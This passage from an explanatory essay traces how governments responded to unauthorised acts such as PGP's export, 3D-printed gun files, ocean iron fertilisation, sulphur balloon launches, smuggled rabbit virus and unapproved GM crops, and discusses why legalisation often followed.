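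The government announced a new policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect the following January. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to foreign individuals and businesses. Programmers could post freely available source code without a review if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and restrictions remained on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

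### How much of this PGP caused

Zimmermann credits PGP with starting the political fight that ended the export controls. He has good grounds for saying that it made them harder to defend, since a ban on exporting a program achieves little once people everywhere have it. Zimmermann says that Robert Morris senior, a retired National Security Agency official and the father of the worm's author, told him in 2004 that the agency had worried that many people would learn from the published source code how to write strong encryption themselves.

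The official documents mostly give commercial reasons for relaxing the export controls. Clinton's memorandum cited the importance of the encryption market to the American economy and the growing use of encryption for legitimate privacy. PGP contributed to that growth, but the memorandum does not name it. Companies had been complaining about the controls for years. In 1994 the head of a computer security firm told senators that they were harming national economic interests (Walker's *Testimony*, 1994). In June 1999 a Senate committee held a hearing on a bill to ease encryption exports, and the bill's full title included the words "Encourage Commerce and Trade" (Senate Commerce Committee, 1999).

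Foreign competition added to the pressure. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to free some mass-market encryption from those controls, and the United States put that agreement into effect with its 2000 rule. The bureau also noted companies' concern that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members, and promised that American exporters would not be disadvantaged.

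Industry pressure and foreign competition would probably have ended most of the controls even if Zimmermann had never released PGP. Programmers influenced the 2000 rule most in its treatment of free source code. Software companies had less to gain from that change, and by dropping the review, the bureau removed the feature that the appeals court had condemned eight months earlier. The bureau said the change was partly a response to "open source" software, which programmers share and improve together, as they had with PGP.

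The new rule came four years after prosecutors had closed Zimmermann's case, so it did not help him. Unlike New Zealand's legalisation of the rabbit virus, the rule was not a direct response to one unauthorized act.

### Defense Distributed and the printed gun

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a small Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department ordered the company to take the files down while officials decided whether the arms export rules covered them. The company obeyed, but people had already copied the files and kept sharing them elsewhere.

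Wilson's company sued in 2015, arguing that the order restrained speech. Lower courts refused to suspend the order, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the docket in Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. The government nevertheless settled in 2018. It agreed to let the company publish the files and paid nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement that July.

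In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) recounts New Jersey's own action against the company. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue if the company published the files for New Jersey residents. The company took them offline and for several months posted them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. As with the PGP book, distribution moved to another medium. In November New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who lacked a manufacturer's licence. When the company resumed online distribution in 2020, it screened out people in New Jersey who had no federal firearms licence, and everyone outside the United States.

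The company also challenged the New Jersey law, citing Bernstein's case and two later ones to argue that code is speech. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the claim. Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code only when someone uses it to express or communicate ideas. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank may be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it. The company had not explained what its files communicated or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to amend its complaint. Under this test, Zimmermann's source code would have a fairly strong claim to protection because other programmers read and improved it, while a ready-to-run copy of PGP would have a weaker one.

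Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from a gun-control group, treats the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict files for printing guns. That overstates the ruling, because the court never decided whether these particular files were protected. In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey at first waived its right to reply, but the Court requested a response, which the state filed on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of early December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

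### Two lessons from a dropped case

Some people conclude from Zimmermann's experience that an investigation can be a punishment in itself. He spent three years facing prison, could not speak openly about his aims, and might not have been able to afford his defence without donated help. Garfinkel suspected that officials had closed the case without explanation to keep everyone else scared. Dubois warned that exporting encryption was still illegal and that anyone who did it would "probably be prosecuted". Such a penalty falls on the innocent as heavily as on the guilty, and no court reviews whether it was deserved. It was also a poor deterrent in this case, because by Zimmermann's account the investigation made PGP more popular.

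Others draw the opposite lesson, that a dropped case invites imitation. Someone who wants to spread software has mostly succeeded once strangers have copied it, and Zimmermann never paid a fine or went to prison. Defense Distributed did something similar 22 years later, in 2013, under the same export law. It then used the encryption cases in court, so it knew the legal history by the time it sued, but there is no good evidence that it published because Zimmermann had escaped charges.

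Bernstein's case suggests the opposite. He clearly knew about the investigation, since his lawyers prepared Zimmermann's declaration for Bernstein's lawsuit, and he went on seeking permission through the courts. But he had asked the State Department before he sued, so he may have been more cautious from the start.

Defense Distributed's later conduct is more informative. The general threat of prison under the export law did not stop the company from posting the Liberator. But it took the files down when the State Department ordered it to, took them down again when New Jersey threatened to sue, and excluded most New Jersey residents after the state passed a criminal law. This fits Nagin's emphasis on certainty, because each time the authorities clearly had this company in mind. But all three actions by the authorities came after the first release, when other people already had the files.

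## Climate experiments without permission: iron in the Pacific and sulphur balloons

Officials have more time to stop a climate experiment than to stop the spread of a program, which no court order can recall once strangers have copied it. The effects of climate experiments fade. A plankton bloom lasts for weeks, and sulphur dioxide in the upper atmosphere reflects sunlight for about a year, so anyone who hopes to cool the planet has to keep repeating the act. A government that responds to the first release could therefore still prevent nearly all of the effect. Two entrepreneurs, Russ George and Luke Iseman, attempted without permission what scientists call geoengineering, a large, deliberate intervention in the climate. Each found another backer or another country when his first venture ran into trouble.

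### Planktos and the 2008 resolution

In 2007 Planktos, an American company that George led, proposed to add iron to the ocean and sell carbon credits for the result. In parts of the ocean that contain little iron, adding some can make phytoplankton multiply. These microscopic plants, which feed the rest of the marine food web, absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. If enough of them sink before being eaten, the carbon may stay in the deep ocean for hundreds of years, although Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR*, a commentary on marine carbon dioxide removal, says nobody has proved this.

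Planktos never carried out the project and went bankrupt in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?*. Its plan had already prompted governments to take up ocean fertilisation under two treaties against dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace the convention. In 2008 the member states resolved that the treaties covered ocean fertilisation and that governments should allow it only for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which projects qualify, according to *Marine geoengineering*, a guide from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. Projects that bring direct financial gain do not qualify, so Planktos could not have sold carbon credits under the framework.

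Governments had responded to Planktos's plan before the company released any iron. But the resolution was not binding and addressed only governments, so a company that ignored it broke no law unless its own country's law prohibited the release. Planktos ran out of money before it became clear whether the resolution would have stopped it.

### A hundred tonnes of iron off Haida Gwaii

George's next backer was Old Massett, a Haida village on the islands of Haida Gwaii off British Columbia, where salmon had declined for years. In 2008 a volcano in the Aleutian Islands had scattered iron-bearing dust across the Gulf of Alaska, and in 2010 Canada's Fraser River had a record salmon run. George thought the iron had fed plankton, which then fed the salmon. Government scientists had suggested in a journal that the two events might be linked, but Maite Maldonado, who studies phytoplankton at the University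 of British Columbia, told Scientific American there was no evidence the region lacked iron.

The village council borrowed $2.5 million, more than a fifth of its annual budget, and set up the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation with George as chief scientist. In July 2012 a crew aboard the fishing boat *Ocean Pearl* released about 110 tonnes of iron compounds, mostly iron sulphate, more than 300 km west of the islands. It was the largest deliberate ocean fertilisation up to then. Satellite images appeared to show a plankton bloom in August, which had faded by September.

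The organisers had reason to know that the project was legally doubtful, because the bank raised concerns about its lawfulness when approving the loan in February 2011. The bank also questioned whether anyone would buy the carbon credits that were supposed to help repay the loan. The organisers went ahead anyway. They described the release as restoring salmon, and George rejected the word "geoengineering" as a smear.

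Canada had accepted the 2008 resolution and the 2010 framework, and it applied them through an existing law, the Canadian Environmental Protection Act of 1999, which prohibits disposal at sea without a permit. Its current guidance to researchers, Government of Canada's *Disposal at sea*, rules out most of the arguments available to the Haida company. The rule covers Canadians, Canadian ships and anyone who loads material in Canada, even on the high seas. The guidance defines fertilisation by the intention to stimulate plant growth in the ocean, whatever the further purpose, so a project meant to help salmon is still covered. A project does not count as research if the company behind it hopes to profit directly from it.

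The weak point was the word "disposal", because someone who pours iron into the sea to feed plankton is using it, not getting rid of it, at least in the ordinary sense. The member states had agreed in 2008 that fertilisation could count as dumping, but their resolution was non-binding, and a criminal court would have had to decide whether the Canadian statute covered it. US investigators had faced much the same difficulty with Phil Zimmermann, when they asked whether posting a program online was an export.

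In March 2013, Environment Canada officers obtained three warrants to search the company's offices, the *Ocean Pearl* and a seafood firm's offices. The company maintained that it had acted legally. It asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to set the warrants aside or declare the alleged offences unenforceable, and to grant an injunction. Justice Peter Voith dismissed the application, and The Canadian Press' *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges* reported that the company faced up to ten charges. In 2016, iPolitics' *Canada still investigating Haida Gwaii ocean fertilizing; new experiment proposed in Chile* reported that the government was still investigating almost four years after the release. Neither report mentions a conviction or a fine, and it is unclear whether prosecutors ever brought the charges.

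The investigation may still have helped deter the company from releasing more iron. In October 2012 Jason McNamee, its operations officer and a director, told reporters that further releases were "part of our business plan", but the company is not known to have carried any out. Fear of prosecution is one possible reason, but the village also had a large debt, doubtful carbon credits and no proof that the iron had helped the salmon.

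The people involved were less easily discouraged than the company. After his business failed, George had found a village willing to pay for the same idea. By 2016 a former director and operations officer of the Haida company, posts McNamee had held, wanted to fertilise the ocean again, off South America. The Canadian investigation was still open, so he knew as much about the risk of prosecution as anyone could, but neither man had yet been penalised. Their persistence is good evidence that a resolution and a slow investigation do not deter committed people, but it is weak evidence of whether a prompt conviction would have deterred them.

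### An amendment that is not yet in force

In October 2013, fifteen months after the Haida release, the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment to make the ban binding. It forbids governments to let anyone place material in the sea for a marine geoengineering technique listed in an annex, unless the annex allows permits for it. So far the annex lists only ocean fertilisation and allows permits only for research. A second annex sets out how to assess the risks. The definition of geoengineering is broad enough for the parties to add other techniques later.

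The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the Protocol's parties, or 37 of 55, have accepted it. Columbia Law School counted six acceptances after the parties' meeting in late 2024. IMO listed nine in 2025: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The total was still nine in OSPAR's *Feeder Report 2026* (2026), a review for the governments that jointly protect the north-east Atlantic. After 13 years, the amendment is 28 acceptances short, and at the average pace so far it would need about 40 more years.

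Part of the delay comes from disagreement about what the amendment should cover. Companies now propose techniques that hardly anyone was selling in 2013. Some involve adding crushed rock or other alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, and others involve growing seaweed and sinking it. At the 2024 meeting, governments discussed three ways to regulate these techniques, and each met objections.

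| Proposal | Opponents | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a new resolution on the other techniques | United Kingdom, United States | The techniques need clearer definitions first |
| Add the techniques to the 2013 amendment | United Kingdom, United States, Finland, Switzerland | Changing a rule that is not in force would cause confusion and could discourage further acceptances |
| Replace the 2013 amendment | Finland | Countries that had accepted it would have to revise their approvals |

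Governments also disagree about commercial involvement. Germany argued that commercial use was not justifiable while most techniques were at an early stage, whereas the United States thought private companies could contribute usefully to research. A government may also feel little urgency, since the rule is already in the 2008 resolution and a country can enact a ban without waiting for others. The Netherlands put the amendment into its own law in 2018. Germany has prohibited all marine geoengineering except fertilisation for research, but it is revising that law to permit research on other techniques.

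### The growth of marine start-ups

The rules on iron do not seem to have deterred companies from experimenting with the ocean in general. The number of start-ups that aim to use the sea to remove carbon dioxide roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020 and again by 2025, when there were more than fifty, according to a German government study that OSPAR cites. Many sell carbon credits in advance, the practice that the 2010 framework was meant to keep out of fertilisation research.

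Few of the newer companies use iron. The same study found that early ventures concentrated on fertilisation and on pumping up nutrient-rich deep water, while recent growth has come from alkaline materials and seaweed. This looks like a shift from a prohibited technique to unlisted ones, but there was also a scientific reason to give up on iron. In experiments, plankton bloomed fairly easily, but it was hard to make the carbon sink because animals usually eat the plankton and return the carbon to the air. In 2009, before the Haida release, a group of ocean scientists had called in *Nature* for an end to iron fertilisation efforts. Companies might therefore have chosen methods such as seaweed even without the London Protocol.

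Many of the start-ups do ask permission. Canary Media describes Running Tide as a former aquaculture company with Stripe and Microsoft among its buyers. The company planned to sink kelp in the deep ocean and worked under a four-year permit from Iceland until it closed in 2024. SeaGen obtained a 49-year lease from Antigua on 500 square kilometres of sea. Planetary Technologies withdrew its proposal for a second trial in Cornwall, in south-west England, after residents objected and the regulator needed more information.

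These companies differ from the Haida venture in two ways that have little to do with fear of punishment. They sell to large corporations that care about their reputations, and they need repeated access to a particular stretch of coast or sea. Both the buyers and the coastal state can therefore refuse them, much as the satellite regulator could refuse Swarm a later licence. The remaining risk is that a company will choose the most accommodating country. In 2025 the treaty members expressed concern about the growth of private and commercial projects and their effects on the poorest countries and small island states.

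### Balloons over Baja California

Iseman, a former director of hardware at the Californian start-up investor Y Combinator, founded Make Sunsets with Andrew Song in 2022. The company copies large volcanic eruptions, which cool the planet by putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There the gas forms fine droplets that reflect sunlight. Make Sunsets fills weather balloons with the gas and lets them rise until they burst, which requires no ship and hardly any money. It claims one gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year, and it sells each gram as a "cooling credit".

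Iseman first launched balloons in April 2022, according to Miller's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. He did so in the Mexican state of Baja California Sur without telling the government. The company did not track or recover the balloons, so it could not say whether the gas reached the stratosphere. The launches had almost no value as an experiment, but they attracted a good deal of publicity. In its newsletter *Make Sunsets Monthly*, forwarded to a mailing list by Lockley (2022), the company explained that *MIT Technology Review* had decided to write about the launches whether or not the company commented. The company also reported having $658,849 in cash, enough for 16 months.

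### What Mexico announced

On 13 January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry and its science council, Conacyt, issued a statement titled *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* ("Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be permitted in Mexico"). Its text is more tentative than a ban, although news reports and officials abroad have often described it as one. It says that the environment ministry "will implement" a strategy to prohibit these practices, and that the government will stop any "large-scale" solar geoengineering, which, taken literally, would not have covered a few balloons. The statement cites no Mexican law that the launches had broken, sets no date for the prohibition and names no penalty.

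The statement also relied on a 2010 decision under the UN's biodiversity treaty, which it called a moratorium still in force, and on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The 2010 decision is a non-binding request for restraint, addressed to governments rather than companies. Near its end, the statement named Make Sunsets as a company that had launched balloons without notice or consent, but it imposed no measures on the company for doing so.

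Four months later, Mexico still had no binding rule. In an interview recorded in May 2023, Agustín Ávila, a senior official at the environment ministry, told C2G (2023), an initiative on the governance of climate intervention, that the launches violated national sovereignty. He said that Mexico intended to publish a decree soon prohibiting solar geoengineering, for both research and commercial use. In April 2025, SRM360, a non-profit that explains sunlight reflection, reported in its news item *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”* that no further details had appeared. On a later page, the EPA treats the Mexican statement as a plan and says that it knows of no country that has explicitly banned deployment.

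The evidence therefore suggests that Mexico announced a ban but had not made it law as of 2025. In an April 2025 press release, the EPA said Make Sunsets was "already banned in Mexico", but it later corrected the statement, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

### From Mexico to Nevada

The statement did get the company out of Mexico. On 18 January, five days after the ministries published it, Make Sunsets announced that it would cease operations there "(if there were any)", according to *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico* (Hiar, 2023). By 12 February Song was in a park in Reno, Nevada, holding a balloon of helium, air and sulphur dioxide, as a photograph in TIME's *Some Politicians Want to Research Geoengineering as a Climate Solution* (2023) shows. The company has since launched balloons from Nevada and California.

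This is the clearest example of displacement among the climate cases. Within a month, the company repeated the act in another country, using the same technique. A balloon and a canister fit in a car, whereas editing embryos requires a clinic and launching a satellite requires a rocket. Iseman told Inside Climate News that the company had two people and used a camper van as its main office. A threat from one government will probably only move such a company, unless neighbouring governments make the same threat.

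American law required much less of the company. Anyone who tries to modify the weather in the United States must report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) but doesn't need its approval. Iseman says the company reports every release. GAO's *Weather Modification*, an audit for Congress, found that NOAA was not fully meeting its responsibilities for these reports and was not fully prepared to oversee reporting on solar geoengineering. In March 2024 David Bookbinder, a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, and others petitioned NOAA to collect reports on weather modification by American citizens abroad and on the sale of cooling credits. Such a rule would have applied to the Mexican launches. A year later, Bookbinder had not heard of any result.

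### The EPA's demand for information

The EPA had known about Make Sunsets since 2023. In April 2025 it sent the company a demand for information under section 114 of the Clean Air Act and gave it 30 days to answer. The questions included how high the balloons released their gas and whether any had burst near the ground. Iseman said one had burst on a barbed-wire fence in Mexico. EPA (2025) complained that nobody knew where the company launched its balloons or bought its gas. Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, promised to "look into all our authorities" and wrote on social media that he had told his staff to take immediate action.

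The EPA had chosen a law that fits the balloon launches badly. The Clean Air Act regulates sulphur dioxide because it can make people who breathe it ill and causes acid rain. Make Sunsets releases tiny amounts of the gas at a height of 14 or 15 miles. SRM360's *Make Sunsets*, an entry in a list of outdoor experiments, reports a total of more than 140 kg from over 160 balloons since February 2023. By Iseman's figures, one flight from San Francisco to New York emits more than 6 kg, so the balloons had released about as much as two dozen such flights. Iseman also cited a threshold of 100 tons a year and argued that the EPA should not even ask about emissions below it. Tracy Hester, who teaches environmental law at the University of Houston, told SRM360 that the Act "doesn't squarely apply" and offers no clear way to regulate the launches.

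A regulator that has to prove harm to air quality will always struggle to act against a small first experiment. Make Sunsets is worrying because its method could be scaled up, which the company openly wants. Bookbinder, who called the EPA's demand ridiculous, worried more that someone might start "ladling tons of stuff into the stratosphere" and that no rule would restrain them. The EPA's motives were also open to doubt, because a month before the demand it had announced 31 actions to loosen rules on air and water pollution.

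The demand seems to have had no consequences. According to the environmental news site Green Prophet, the company says two former EPA lawyers helped it reply. A blog post, *Sunset Makers* (2025), says the company sent a 20-page reply in May 2025 and that the EPA had imposed no fine or shutdown by November. A blog is a weak source, but this account is consistent with Hester's doubts and the company's survival.

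Iseman admitted that the letter was "surprising and scary, frankly", but he also told SRM360 that the company would not be deterred and would keep delivering credits to its more than 875 customers. Miller found him emboldened by criticism and suspected that articles about him, including Miller's own, lent him legitimacy. A company that sells a cause to the public can gain from an official attack, as Zimmermann believed PGP had. The EPA would have had to impose a penalty for its threat to hurt the company, and it had no clear power to do so.

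Make Sunsets had 13 months of cash left by December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). The company had reported 16 months at the end of 2022, before Mexico's statement and the EPA's letter. Its reserves would therefore last nearly as long as before, although two governments had objected to it.

Investors have nevertheless given far more money to a competitor that says it will wait for governments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company, is developing reflective particles and wants governments as its customers. It had raised $15 million by April 2024, when Make Sunsets had raised a little over $1.2 million, according to Michigan Public (2024). Young (2026) reported in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that Stardust's total had reached $75 million by September 2026. Investors may simply prefer its technology. But a company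 that intends to cool the whole planet needs a customer who can pay for it, and only governments are likely to be rich enough. Stardust therefore has more reason to seek consent than Make Sunsets, which sells $10 gifts to worried consumers.

### State bans and the fear of aircraft trails

American states have gone further than the federal government. Tennessee was the first to ban solar geoengineering, and Florida and Louisiana followed. Florida's law of June 2025 prohibits releasing a substance into the state's air to alter the weather, climate, temperature or strength of sunlight. The ban would cover a single balloon like Iseman's. A violation is a felony punishable by a fine of up to $100,000 and up to five years in prison, which is longer than He Jiankui served.

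The Florida law applies to releases based on their purpose, rather than on the amount of pollution and the harm it does, as under the Clean Air Act. A Florida prosecutor therefore avoids the EPA's problem of having to show that a few grams of gas hurt anyone. Oddly, a scientist who released a few grams of sulphur dioxide to study how the droplets form could go to prison, while a power station may emit tonnes of it a day within its permit because those emissions are not intended to cool anything.

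Much of the support for these laws has come from believers in "chemtrails", who wrongly think that governments secretly spray chemicals in the white trails behind aircraft. The trails are mostly frozen water vapour from the engines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues that this misinformation drove the bans, and that legislators confused chemtrails with proposals to put reflective particles in the stratosphere. Florida has presented its law as a success in stopping geoengineering, although none was going on there. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes how the campaign has continued through a group called The GeoFight, which uses lawsuits, donations and social media against sunlight-reflecting technologies.

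Real experiments helped the campaigners too. Make Sunsets was releasing sulphur dioxide to dim sunlight without asking anyone, and the head of the EPA said so publicly. The EPA page that describes Florida's law also discusses plans by the University of Washington to spray salt water into clouds at sea, on a scale that satellites could detect. Legislators could therefore want a rule without believing in secret spraying. But the timing suggests that the balloons were not the main cause. State legislators took up the subject in large numbers more than two years after Mexico's dispute with the company began, and Make Sunsets did not launch balloons in any of the three states with bans.

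Legislators' enthusiasm for bans may have peaked. By April 2025 they had proposed bans in 31 states. In the 2026 session they introduced 70 bills in 29 states to restrict geoengineering or weather modification, and only one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The group does not list Nevada or California, where Iseman says he launches, among the states with bans, so he has had no need to move again.

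### University scientists

The bans most affect researchers who would have asked permission. A university cannot move to Nevada within a month to avoid a ban, and its lawyers will not let it ignore a felony statute. Mexico's promised decree would have had the same effect, since Ávila said it would cover all research. Victor Smetacek, a German marine biologist who had taken part in a successful iron experiment in 2004, had already told Scientific American after the Haida release that it would make "legitimate, transparent" experiments more difficult.

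Local officials in Alameda, California, did not need fines or prison terms to stop a university experiment. Researchers had set up a machine on an old warship to spray fine salt particles, as a step toward learning whether such sprays could brighten clouds. They hoped to continue for months, but the officials halted the project after it had run for a total of 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won’t Stop Rich Donors from Trying*. Make Sunsets, by contrast, continued after a national government had objected and a federal agency had threatened it.

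This restraint is hard to attribute to how the authorities treated George or Iseman. Ocean scientists had turned against iron fertilisation before Canada searched any offices. University researchers also depend on employers, public funders and ship owners, any of whom can refuse them, whatever happens to a start-up. The University of Washington, for example, had received federal funds in 2021 for computer modelling and reportedly hoped to use government ships and aircraft later.

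Private money makes that control less certain. After the Alameda project ended, donors said its end would not change their plans, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a large American environmental group, signalled it would begin funding research on solar geoengineering. Donors can pay for a scientist's work when a public agency will not, but most scientists still need a university to employ them and a place that will let them run the experiment.

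## Rabbit virus and modified seeds: acts made lawful afterwards

A virus or a seed can multiply without further help from the person who released it, unlike sulphur from a balloon. Farmers in New Zealand, Brazil and India have used a virus or seeds that the authorities had refused or not yet approved. Officials in all three countries later legalized at least part of the result, but they differed in how much they forgave and what they required in return.

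### New Zealand: road-blocks, then permission

On 2 July 1997, New Zealand's agriculture ministry refused an application to import rabbit calicivirus, which kills most infected adult rabbits within days. Someone smuggled the virus in, apparently before the ministry announced its decision. South Island farmers minced infected organs in kitchen blenders and spread the liquid on bait. By late August, rabbits were dying around the town of Cromwell.

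The ministry first tried to contain the virus. Police at road-blocks searched vehicles for rabbit remains, and four farms needed permission to move livestock or carcasses. Importing an unwanted organism carried up to five years in prison. But the Otago Daily Times' *1997* (1997), a report from the first days, said ministry staff were already saying in private that they could never eradicate the virus.

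Donald and Sally Young, on whose land officials first found the rabbit virus, told New Zealand Geographic for *A virus to cure a plague* that they had to infect as many rabbits as possible before anyone noticed. Donald Young dribbled some of his supply onto 10 tonnes of feed that the regional council had left on his airstrip, and council staff unknowingly spread it over more than 1,000 hectares. Other farmers hid vials around their properties in case officials succeeded in wiping the virus out.

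The government gave way in stages, first issuing regulations on the virus that took effect on 24 September, about a month after the discovery. On 3 December an official signed the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Permitting Certain Actions in Relation to RCD* (1997), which allowed anyone to release the virus or spread it among wild rabbits, and allowed holders of the virus to multiply and sell it. Deliberately infecting an owned rabbit was still prohibited.

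The Parliament of New Zealand's *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998* (1998) declared the September regulations valid from the day they took effect, evidently because lawmakers doubted that they were, and then revoked them. The Act also treated the virus as established in New Zealand from that day, so a restriction on new organisms no longer applied to it. But the Act went back only to 24 September, so on its wording it did not help the smuggler or farmers who had spread the virus in August.

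Those people escaped punishment for other reasons. At a public meeting in Cromwell, nobody would tell visiting politicians how the virus had arrived. Lockwood Smith, the agriculture minister, then offered people who had spread it immunity from prosecution in exchange for information. No prosecution is known to have followed, and more than a decade later the smuggler's identity was still unknown. In 2008, some farmers still feared prosecution and asked New Zealand Geographic's reporter how they could be sure that talking would not lead to it.

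The reasons for the July refusal made it easier for the government to reverse the decision. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), a review by an independent watchdog, notes that the official who refused the application doubted that the virus would work well and that the applicants could manage it, but did not think it threatened people or other species. The government could therefore permit the virus in September without contradicting its own finding on safety.

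### Brazil: three harvests and a permanent law

Growers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, planted soybeans smuggled from Argentina. The plants were genetically modified to survive a herbicide, so growers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. A company had applied in 1998 to sell such seed in Brazil, but a court blocked it.

In early 2003 the growers had a harvest that nobody could lawfully sell. President Lula's government responded with a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. According to the law firm Machado Meyer, the measure exempted that year's crop from the law on genetically modified organisms to avoid heavy losses. Two more provisional measures followed.

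| Measure | What growers could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Sell the 2003 harvest | Sale as grain or in another form that could not be planted; no use as seed |
| September 2003 | Plant and sell the 2004 harvest | Signed undertaking by 9 December 2003; planting in practice confined to Rio Grande do Sul |
| October 2004 | Plant and sell the 2005 harvest | Own saved seed only, sown by the end of 2004; sale until 31 January 2006, then destruction of leftover stock |

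The law that confirmed the first measure, reproduced in FAOLEX, a UN database of food and farming law, prohibited using or selling the 2003 crop as seed. Six months after the first measure, the second let growers plant seed they had saved from that crop. The government was divided over the second measure. Vice president José Alencar, standing in for Lula, put off signing it for several days, according to Agência Brasil's *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop* (2003).

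In return, growers had to sign a "term of commitment, responsibility and adjustment of conduct". The Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 10.814, de 15 de dezembro de 2003* (2003), which confirmed the second measure, let them hand it in at a post office or at a branch of either of two state banks. The environmental news site O Eco reported that the third measure required growers to describe their property and the area they meant to plant. The state therefore learned who was growing the soybeans, which New Zealand's offer of immunity had failed to achieve. The commitment resembled Swarm Technologies' consent decree, though Swarm also had to pay a penalty.

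Speroto, the head of a farmers' federation, considered the undertaking a humiliation. He complained to O Eco that the government had allowed planting three years in a row while pretending to be undecided, and that growers could not live "on parole". Officials had begun preparing for permanent approval much earlier. In December 2003 the agriculture ministry (Ministério da Agricultura, Pecuária e Abastecimento) opened a provisional register for modified soybean varieties through its *Instrução Normativa nº 21, de 19 de dezembro de 2003* (2003).

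Brazil's Biosafety Law, Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 11.105, de 24 de março de 2005* (2005), made the exceptions permanent. It authorised the production and sale of registered herbicide-tolerant soybean seed and let growers plant the grain they had saved, but it kept criminal penalties for releasing other modified organisms without permission. The law also created a national biosafety council and reorganised the technical commission that assesses modified organisms.

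### India: a rival's seed approved

In 2001 officials found cotton in Gujarat, in western India, with a bacterial gene that made it poisonous to bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. A local company, Navbharat Seeds, had sold the seed as an ordinary hybrid, and farmers had planted thousands of hectares with it. India had not yet approved any genetically modified crop.

In October 2001 the national committee that approves modified organisms ordered the crop destroyed. The harvest was already under way, farmers had picked and sold much of the cotton, and the state authorities did not carry out most of the order. Burning the fields would have taken a good crop from thousands of families in a year when bollworms had ruined many of their neighbours. The regulator pursued Navbharat instead of the growers.

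In March 2002, five months after the order, the committee approved three insect-resistant hybrids from Mahyco, the Indian partner of the American company Monsanto. Mahyco had spent years on trials and had asked for permission. The approval did not cover Navbharat's hybrid, which remained unlawful. Farmers could now lawfully grow cotton with the same kind of gene, but many in Gujarat kept planting cheaper unapproved seed descended from Navbharat's. Because approved and unapproved cotton grew side by side, inspectors could no longer identify an illegal crop by its resistance to bollworms.

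India's regulators later faced the same problem with cotton that was also modified to survive a herbicide. Monsanto's Indian partner withdrew its application for such a variety in 2016. By 2017 officials were finding unapproved versions in several states, and farmers' groups later planted them openly.

### Why legalisation was the cheapest course

Punishment becomes less likely for each person as more people join in. Suppose an agency can prosecute k people a year out of n offenders, chosen at random. Each faces a probability of k/n, so Becker's condition becomes

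(k/n) × f > G, or n < k × f / G.

If the agency can handle ten cases, a conviction costs the offender $100,000, and the act is worth $20,000 to each offender, the threat deters people only while there are fewer than 50 offenders. With 500, the expected penalty for each falls to $2,000. A person who gives the virus to a neighbour therefore makes both of them safer, as long as neither informs on the other. Donald Young delivered some of the virus to two or so other farmers while taking his own supply home.

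The gain can also be large compared with any fine a court is likely to impose. New Zealand Geographic reports that one farmer near Cromwell was spending $120,000 a year on poisoning and shooting rabbits. Pete Davis, another farmer, said some of his friends would have left farming the next year without the virus.

An irreversible result removes the other main reason to enforce the rule, which is to prevent harm. Searches and seizures can do that only while officials can still recover the organism. After that, enforcement can only punish and set an example, and it may do further damage. Keeping the ban in New Zealand would have stopped regional councils from using the virus properly, but the virus would have kept spreading among rabbits anyway. In Brazil, the result was reversible in principle, but destroying the soybeans would have imposed costs on a large part of one state's economy.

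Governments that face this choice have reason to legalise even if they would rather be known for refusing. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out afterwards. Lockwood Smith had warned the official who refused the virus that farmers would probably bring it in illegally, and he was later the minister who offered them immunity. The pressure to legalise was weaker for encryption, where officials relaxed the rules years after PGP had spread.

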